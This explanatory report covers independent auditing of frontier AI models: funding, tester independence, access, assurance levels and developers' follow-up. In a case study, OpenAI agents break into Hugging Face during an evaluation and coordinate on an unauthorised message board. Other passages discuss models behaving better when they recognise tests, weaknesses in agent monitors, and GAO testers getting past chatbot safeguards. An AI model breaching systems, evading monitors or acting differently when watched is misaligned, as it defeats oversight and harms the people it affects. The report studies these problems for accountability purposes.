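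The factories, however, chose and paid the auditors, and reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The pollution board assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the board never followed up.

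Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed the auditors' position in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
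- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within about ten days. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

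The second-year bonus resembled a vigilant incentive, because an auditor could earn it at a clean factory as easily as at a dirty one.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported and true pollution in both groups. Auditors under the old system had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' checks found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings.

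| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

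The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from hiring better people. This suggests that incentives can reduce auditors' bias, and that removing a few dishonest firms would have achieved little, because the same firms behaved well or badly depending on who had hired them.

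About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

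The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. The board's enforcement probably explains why those factories made the cuts. It rarely closed or disconnected a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it threatened or took such action in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the dirtiest factories the most reason to cut. If Alder faces no penalty whatever a report contains, it may not change its behaviour even with a more truthful tester.

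Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly through cleaner air and water. These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors.

### Why the experiment cannot single out one remedy

Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks, or the back-checks without the higher fee. Testing every combination would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each for reliable results.

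There is some evidence that both incentive pay and back-checks made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors who had recently experienced a back-check also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, and something else may have changed at the same time.

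Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If a central pool pays more but nobody checks the work, an auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it to the factory. If someone checks the work but factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And if officials assign auditors but the fee does not cover the measurements, auditors will keep inventing them. This reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from economic theory, not from the experiment's results.

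The package's back-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a back-check measured the same chemicals at the same outlet with the same equipment, but two competent teams attacking Alder-3's safeguard might get different results because one had a cleverer idea. Paying testers for agreement with a back-check could then penalize the better team or encourage testers to use only standard attacks.

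Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could all measure pollution at a textile plant. The few dozen AI testers in the world have different specialities, so a random draw could send a cybersecurity team to examine a biological safeguard. Testers also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they have to learn a client's books.

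The state also enforced Gujarat's audit requirement. A factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, and the board had disconnected about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study. Most AI testers, by contrast, work at the developer's invitation. Gujarat's old system was also unusually bad, because auditors were paid so little that they skipped the measurements. AI testers who do run their tests have less room for improvement, so a similar reform would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment is strong evidence that independence from the client matters, but its 80 percent figure does not apply to AI.

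### Enron and the reforms that followed

The American energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s after a large accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. A single scandal can't show how much the fees mattered, since Andersen's staff may also have been careless or too close to Enron's managers.

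In 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates poor work and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

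The reforms dealt with consulting and supervision but left the audited company paying its auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. One reason may be that audited companies benefit from the present arrangement and are well organised, while investors are scattered. AI developers are also a small, well-organised group, although some now say they want change.

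### How AI testers get their money

Some prominent AI testers refuse developers' money. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets most of its funding from foundations, pooled philanthropic funds and individual donors. It also receives support from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier systems, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The ban on employee donations is stricter than its earlier policy. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

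Testers that rely on donors can raise a lot of money. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is about seven times the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre, although the commitments may cover several years. The research institute Epoch AI, another nonprofit, tests models' mathematical ability and also relies mainly on donors. Its *Support us* page lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

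Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A tester with one dominant donor also has an incentive to please that donor. A donor who worries about AI may welcome alarming reports, much as a developer welcomes reassuring ones. Donors are less dangerous than developers in one respect, because they do not control access to the model.

METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for free computing. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free. The article noted that OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, supplied its main tool and funded it. METR's recent funding commitments are more than 170 times that amount, so it could buy its own credits for an important investigation, but a small tester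 could not. Even METR can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer.

METR refuses payment, but its staff still face pressure. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. Since METR takes no fees, the pressure presumably comes from its need for future access. METR has still published unwelcome results. In 2026 its staff reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Outsiders can't tell whether the pressure softened or removed other findings.

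Commercial evaluators have the same need for access and also need the fees, but their work can still be useful. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, a law professor, discusses Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods for over a century and is now paid by manufacturers. He thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could injure, so manufacturers want a test that buyers trust. By the same reasoning, a commercial tester could honestly test whether Alder-3 gives hospitals accurate medical advice. It has less reason to be strict when testing whether the model helps someone attack a stranger, because the victim is not the customer.

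Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signers also want several groups to have the same access as a developer's own safety staff. If Alder admits several groups, it can't silence criticism by dropping one of them. But unless all of them publish, Alder could quote only the most favorable report, and extra testers would give it more reports to choose from.

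### Taking the choice away from the developer

Even with editorial control and disclosure, the developer still decides which testers get access. Other proposals have someone else choose the tester, pay the tester, or both. The table compares these proposals by who could punish a tester for a report they disliked.

| Arrangement | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who can drop the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
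| Developer hires a firm | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Donors fund a nonprofit | Developer and tester agree | Donors, with free computing from the developer | Developer, by refusing access; donors, by ending grants |
| State assignment | State officials | Developer, through fees | State officials |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | The fund |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse; the developer, if it can leave |
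| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of the developer's premium | Insurer; the developer, by changing insurer |

Having the state assign testers comes closest to the Gujarat reform, and a panel appointed by California's governor asked the state to consider it. The main worry is that developers won't cooperate fully. Testing a frontier model often requires help from the developer's engineers, who can respond slowly to an unwelcome tester and answer only the exact question asked. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment just satisfies a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes.

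In Gujarat, factories with assigned auditors submitted reports about as often as other factories, so they did not boycott the scheme. But a pollution auditor mostly needs physical access to a factory's chimney and drain. For AI, the state would have to specify what access and help an assigned tester must receive, and penalise developers that obstruct the tester. Officials could also favour certain testers when they assign work. Drawing lots among the testers qualified for each task would limit this, though it does little when only two are qualified.

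In a pooled model, developers pay into a shared fund that hires the testers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for testers, move them to a different developer after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute as well. Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment.

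Critics can fairly object that the industry would still pay for its own oversight. Although developers compete, they might all prefer short, cheap tests, and they could withhold money from a fund that became too strict. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding.

Pooling contributions still makes it much harder for one company to punish a tester. If Alder is one of five equal contributors and leaves in anger, the fund loses 20 percent of its income, while a tester that Alder had hired directly would lose the entire contract. A joint threat to leave by all five would work unless a law made the contributions compulsory and fixed the formula for setting them. Such a law would also stop developers from saving money by staying out.

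The Federation of American Scientists proposes a neutral federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits, and act as an intermediary between auditors and developers. It argues that Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide independent technical oversight themselves, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work.

Industry fees would be opt-in, which is the scheme's weak point. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to stay out, and one that can leave after a bad report can again dismiss its tester. Supporters could reply that a voluntary scheme can start sooner, and that developers who stay out will lose sales once large customers ask for a clearinghouse report. They could also make members join for several years at a time. These answers would work better for companies that sell to hospitals and governments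 than for one whose main danger lies in what it does with a model internally. The clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight, so it might still face the political pressure that the Federation fears for agencies.

Weil would replace the paid verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the risk itself or hire a tester to do so. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money when the claims arrived. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed to understand electricity. Car insurers today fund crash-prevention ratings that cover the safety of pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys.

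Such policies would be hard to price without a history of losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there were losses to study, and that they can charge more when they have little evidence. They could keep up with the technology by writing one-year policies and reassessing a developer when it starts a major training run.

Insurance works less well for extreme disasters, because an insurer can't lose more money than it has. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and Alder-3 has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average yearly harm is $1 billion, but the insurer's average yearly loss is only $10 million, so it will take about 1 percent of the harm into account. Weil accepts that for the worst risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

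Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, as American nuclear operators do, which would give each an interest in its rivals' safety. Weil adds that precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing AI agents and guarding models against theft, also make catastrophes less likely. That seems right for escaped agents and stolen models. It is less convincing for safeguards against biological misuse, whose failure has never caused an insured loss. Public oversight of that risk would need much of the expertise that Weil hopes governments can do without.

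A fund or a clearinghouse is probably better suited to such risks, but it would need back-checks, which none of these proposals makes central. It could have a second team repeat one in five evaluations, as in Gujarat. If each evaluation costs $1 million, this would raise the average cost to $1.2 million. The second team would also need access to the model, so the fund would have to make Alder agree to that access before anyone knew what the first team had found.

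## What testers can see and what happens after they report

Even a tester that Alder cannot choose or dismiss sees only what Alder shows it, and its report protects people only once someone acts on it. A developer has several chances to stop the process between the first request and a confirmed repair, usually without breaking any rule.

### From request to re-test

The table follows one assessment of Alder-3's safeguard against biological misuse. It assumes that Alder takes part voluntarily and that no official can overrule it.

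| Step | Who can block it | What the tester can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Alder, by inviting nobody | Refusing terms that make the promised work impossible |
| Access | Alder, by withholding records, model versions or time | Stating what it asked for and did not get |
| Testing | Alder, by helping slowly or limiting use of the model | Choosing suitable tests and running them competently |
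| Draft report | The tester, by leaving out a finding | Reporting everything important, including its doubts |
| Developer review | Alder, by delaying or demanding cuts | Correcting errors without softening true findings |
| Publication | Alder, if the contract gives it a veto | Telling readers that something is missing |
| Response | Alder, by doing nothing | Describing the fault clearly enough for Alder to fix it |
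| Re-test | Alder, by refusing access to the repaired model | Saying whether it has checked the repair itself |

Alder's consent matters less when a tester needs only the access that any member of the public has. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 test of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators got past each one's safeguards in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Developers can't prepare for a covert test, but it happens after release and reveals little about why a safeguard failed.

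The tester needs Alder's help to test Alder-3 before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio narrowed its Astra assessment to fit the short time that OpenAI offered. A tester that tells readers which questions it dropped for lack of time is responsible only for the ones it kept.

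Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors when they review a report, but no undue influence on its conclusions. If Alder shows that the tester attacked an outdated version of the filter, the tester should change its report. It should refuse a request to replace "fails in one in twenty determined attempts" with "performs strongly", because the facts are the same. A record of every change Alder requested would help an official tell the two kinds of request apart later.

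The contract determines whether Alder can stop publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. The paper also discusses exit clauses, which might persuade more developers to take part but would let them suppress bad findings altogether. It recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly and a guarantee that developers can't block findings.

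Test results can be published without giving everyone the full report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report to the developer and to the public body that oversees the testers. A hospital using Alder-3 would learn how the model performs in its own setting without seeing Alder's trade secrets, while standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous results from many tests. At least one body outside Alder would then know about the one-in-twenty failure, even if the public version left it out.

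Outside testers may not check whether a company has fixed the weaknesses they report. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported weaknesses in the version it had examined. OpenAI replied that it had patched the ones affecting its live system. METR said it had not evaluated that claim, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

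After the GAO tests, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and said that Astra generally refused more often or gave safer answers, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports. The GAO did not independently verify this. Replaying old requests is also a weak test of how Astra handles attackers who change their approach when the first one fails.

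A re-test has to be large enough to detect whether a repair made any difference. Suppose that Alder adds a filter and the tester makes 20 new attacks, all unsuccessful. If the filter did nothing and 5 percent of attacks still work, the chance of this result is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. To make a clean result unlikely (below 5 percent) when the true failure rate is *p*, the tester needs *n* attacks such that

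(1 − *p*)^*n* < 0.05, or roughly *n* > 3 / *p* when *p* is small.

The tester therefore needs about 60 attacks, all unsuccessful, to rule out the old rate of 5 percent, and about 300 to rule out 1 percent. The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and equally likely to work, so it overstates the filter's protection if real attackers learn from each attempt. When Alder offers the tester one afternoon to confirm the repair, the tester should tell Alder what rate it can rule out in that time.

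### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much of a report depends on unverified claims from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | Access and scope | Confidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information that the company supplies about a particular system | Limited, because the company's information could be wrong or incomplete | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
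| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and more of the company as a whole | Higher, with less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Higher again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, with still less taken on trust | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

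Suppose Alder gives its tester a copy of Alder-3 with a stricter filter than customers will get. At AAL-1, the tester might run excellent tests and never notice the difference. At AAL-2, it could ask engineers how the two versions differ and compare their answers with internal records, which would catch a careless mistake and perhaps a clumsy lie. It could rule out a competent attempt to deceive it only at AAL-4. Most developers probably don't plan to deceive anyone, but a government relying on the report for a dangerous model may not want to depend on the developer's honesty.

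Much testing falls short of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the testing.

Reaching a higher level takes time, but a longer visit would not be enough if Alder still chose every document. The length of an assessment also depends on how fast its subject changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments for governance and safety culture. They would add a review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of parts that change constantly. Each finding would include its assumptions and expire when they no longer held. A finding about Alder-3's filter might expire the day Alder changes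 the filter, while a finding about who approves access to the model's weights could last until the next periodic assessment.

Deep access also creates risks for Alder, because someone could steal its secrets from a tester's laptop. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some of the team see the most sensitive material, on Alder's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that Alder can't share directly, although the tester would have to trust the summary.

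### What AEF-1 requires

Several testing organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. It includes questions about the test conditions and the tester's conflicts of interest. Outsiders know how little time SecureBio had with Astra because of SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure. Readers who know that a tester had little time can give less weight to a report that it found nothing.

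METR has disclosed personal ties as well as financial ones. It said in one report that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

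AEF-1 makes bad testing conditions visible but does not improve them. It did not get SecureBio any more time. A tester that refused every assessment as short as SecureBio's might get no work before a release, leaving the public with no outside test. Developers would find it harder to ignore a joint refusal by the leading testers, especially now that several developers have publicly promised outside assessment, but a tester that wanted the contract could still accept the terms the others had refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate the terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

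### Why full access still leaves doubt

Even if Alder gave the tester three months, every record and unlimited use of Alder-3, the tester would still have to predict how the model would behave in untested situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

Agents are hard to test partly because they can encounter so many situations. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question, an agent may work for days with other agents and with software its developer has never seen. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that expanding a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds many more sources of variation. A tester could examine one copy of Alder-3 thoroughly and still learn little about how a thousand copies would behave if they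 could exchange messages.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them and behave better as a result. If Alder-3 recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, while it fails at a rate *f* in real use, then

measured failure rate = (1 − *a*) × *f*.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, recognises 90 percent of its tests, and fails 10 percent of the time otherwise, the tester will measure a failure rate of 1 percent. Running more tests reduces the uncertainty in a small re-test, but it doesn't reduce this error. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

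Testing is still useful despite these doubts. Mallen thinks evaluations have provided fairly strong evidence that when today's models game a task, they are not doing so for some very long-term goal. But the doubts limit what a tester should be accountable for. A tester can answer for how Alder-3 behaved under stated conditions and for how closely it tried to match real use. It should not promise that the model will behave the same way everywhere, and Alder should not advertise the report as if the tester had promised this.

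### The Hugging Face investigation

After an incident, an investigator can study what the system did in the real world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher on contract to METR, worked at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after their drafts raised questions and noted gaps, and they spent six days there in total. On the first two visits they had about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. On the third, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196. They also received the messages that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message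 board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI gave METR $400,000 in credits for the inquiry, and METR took no fee for its investigators' time. The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model do most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

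The Next Web reported that Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. METR had already pointed out that people alone could not have investigated so much material in the time available. Both points seem right, and they suggest that an investigation on this scale needs more people and a model from a different developer to do the analysis.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. As a result, METR's report leaves some of the most important matters open:

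- How the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could address it, were out of scope.
- So were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's planned repairs.
- METR could not question the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and withdrawn it even from its own researchers.
- METR believed that it had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. It found no successful deletion of records by agents but could not exclude it.

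METR could check some of what OpenAI gave it. For example, it traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, which suggested that few relevant agents were missing. For other matters, such as whether the records were unredacted, it relied on OpenAI's assurance and on finding no sign to the contrary. This reliance on the company is typical of the lower assurance levels, though few outsiders have had such detailed access to an incident.

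OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except METR's description of the general scope and terms. It also limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said the report noted any other removals important to its conclusions. It also admitted that considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

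This kind of candour is useful, and the report still revealed embarrassing facts, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But METR can vouch only for its account of what the agents did and why. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so readers have to rely on OpenAI to know whether the cause is gone.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in more depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations, The Decoder reported. A standing arrangement would have an advantage over an invitation because the company and the researchers would agree on the questions and publication terms before either knew how bad the findings were.

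### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Outside investigators depend on employees who can explain the company's data. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation. In October 2026 he and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had fired them the week before.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he replied that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face case, said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the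 company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. The three warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it added that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. OpenAI also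 said it agreed with their recommendations on outside research and monitoring. METR declined to comment.

Later in October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes's summary of the report, the staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

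Outsiders can't decide between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published what information the researchers mishandled and some of the messages may no longer exist. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. A company that gives outsiders access to its secrets needs rules for handling them, and an employee can break those rules while doing valuable safety work. But if staff believe a frank answer to an outside tester could get them fired, they will say less, whatever the true reason for these dismissals. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November.

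Developers could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing which employees may talk to a tester, on what subjects and through which channels. Those channels should keep records that neither side can delete. An employee accused of saying too much, or a company accused of inventing a pretext, could then point to the agreement and the records.

### How often developers document a response

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines what usually happens to testers' findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then searched for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

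| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that could indicate a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and documented company response | 154 |

To be among the 211, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible hazard by the standards of the developers' own published safety frameworks. This last condition makes the selection harder for companies to dismiss, because they had said they took these kinds of hazards seriously.

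A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. By this strict standard, 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 14 percent, received a response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one of these cases involved binding action, which is unsurprising because few governments can force a developer to change a model.

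Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings that have no documented response. A developer might keep quiet about a repair because describing it would help attackers find a way around it. It might have fixed ten reported weaknesses with one general change and never listed them, or withdrawn the model before anyone asked. Lawyers may also advise against a statement that could look like an admission of fault. In their replies to the GAO, four companies described their work to strengthen safeguards. General statements like these would probably fail the Belfer Center's test even if the improvements included the right repair.

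Developers responded to 14 percent of the significant findings if they quietly fixed none of the 154, 57 percent if they fixed half, and 100 percent if they fixed them all. The published figures are compatible with each of these rates. The Belfer Center study therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

The sample may also miss some successes, because it can't include faults that a tester found privately and never published, even if the developer repaired them before release. However, some of the 25 documented repairs may have failed. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also takes judgment. Casper has co-written papers calling for deeper access for evaluators, and a team with other views might judge some responses differently, though it would have to reclassify a great many findings to reverse the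 result.

A developer's silence causes problems even when it has fixed the fault. The tester doesn't know there is anything to re-test, and other developers with the same weakness can't learn from the repair. A hospital that reads about a failure in Alder-3 can't tell whether the fault has been fixed. A developer could avoid much of this, without helping attackers, by publishing a reference number, the date of the repair and the name of whoever checked it.

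### Follow-up duties from other industries

The Belfer Center study also compares the accountability structures of AI evaluation organisations with those of established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI could use formal mechanisms, inspired by those sectors, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. For Alder-3's safeguard, they might work as follows, with invented deadlines:

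1. **Access:** Alder must give a qualified tester the model and the relevant records for 20 business days.
2. **Response:** Within 10 days of the report, Alder must accept the one-in-twenty finding or explain in writing why it is wrong.
3. **Remediation:** Alder must repair the safeguard within 30 days, or restrict the model until it has.
4. **Verification:** The tester, or a second team, attacks the repaired safeguard and reports whether it holds.
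5. **Follow-up:** Someone checks again after the next major update, in case the fault has returned.

Comparing structures doesn't show how much difference these mechanisms would make. As in Gujarat, their effect would probably depend on whether someone penalised those who ignored a bad report.

Partial adoption could backfire, because if Alder could avoid all five duties by never inviting a tester, it would have a new reason not to invite one, or to choose one that rarely finds anything. The duties to respond and repair therefore need to be adopted together with the duty to give access. Officials would also need a way to settle disputes over findings, since Alder's objections will sometimes be correct.

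A duty that applied only to significant risks would have covered 179 findings in about three and a half years, or roughly one a week across the whole industry. A small office could read one response a week and ask for a re-test when it was not convinced, though the number of findings would rise with more testing.

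## How laws and voluntary agreements divide the work

A law could settle in advance much of what Alder now negotiates with its tester, such as access, publication and repairs. Most existing laws leave these matters to Alder. How much a regime leaves to the developer depends on its answers to six questions: who sets the safety standard, who tests, who chooses the tester, who sees the findings, who can order a change, and who supervises the tester. California has gone into the most detail. It enacted three relevant laws in less than a year, and in November 2026 a state report recommended changing most of the state's answers to these questions.

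### SB 53 and the developer's own standard

California has twice come close to requiring outside audits. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo third-party safety audits (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). An earlier version of its successor, SB 53, would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' objections. Newsom signed the bill without it in September 2025.

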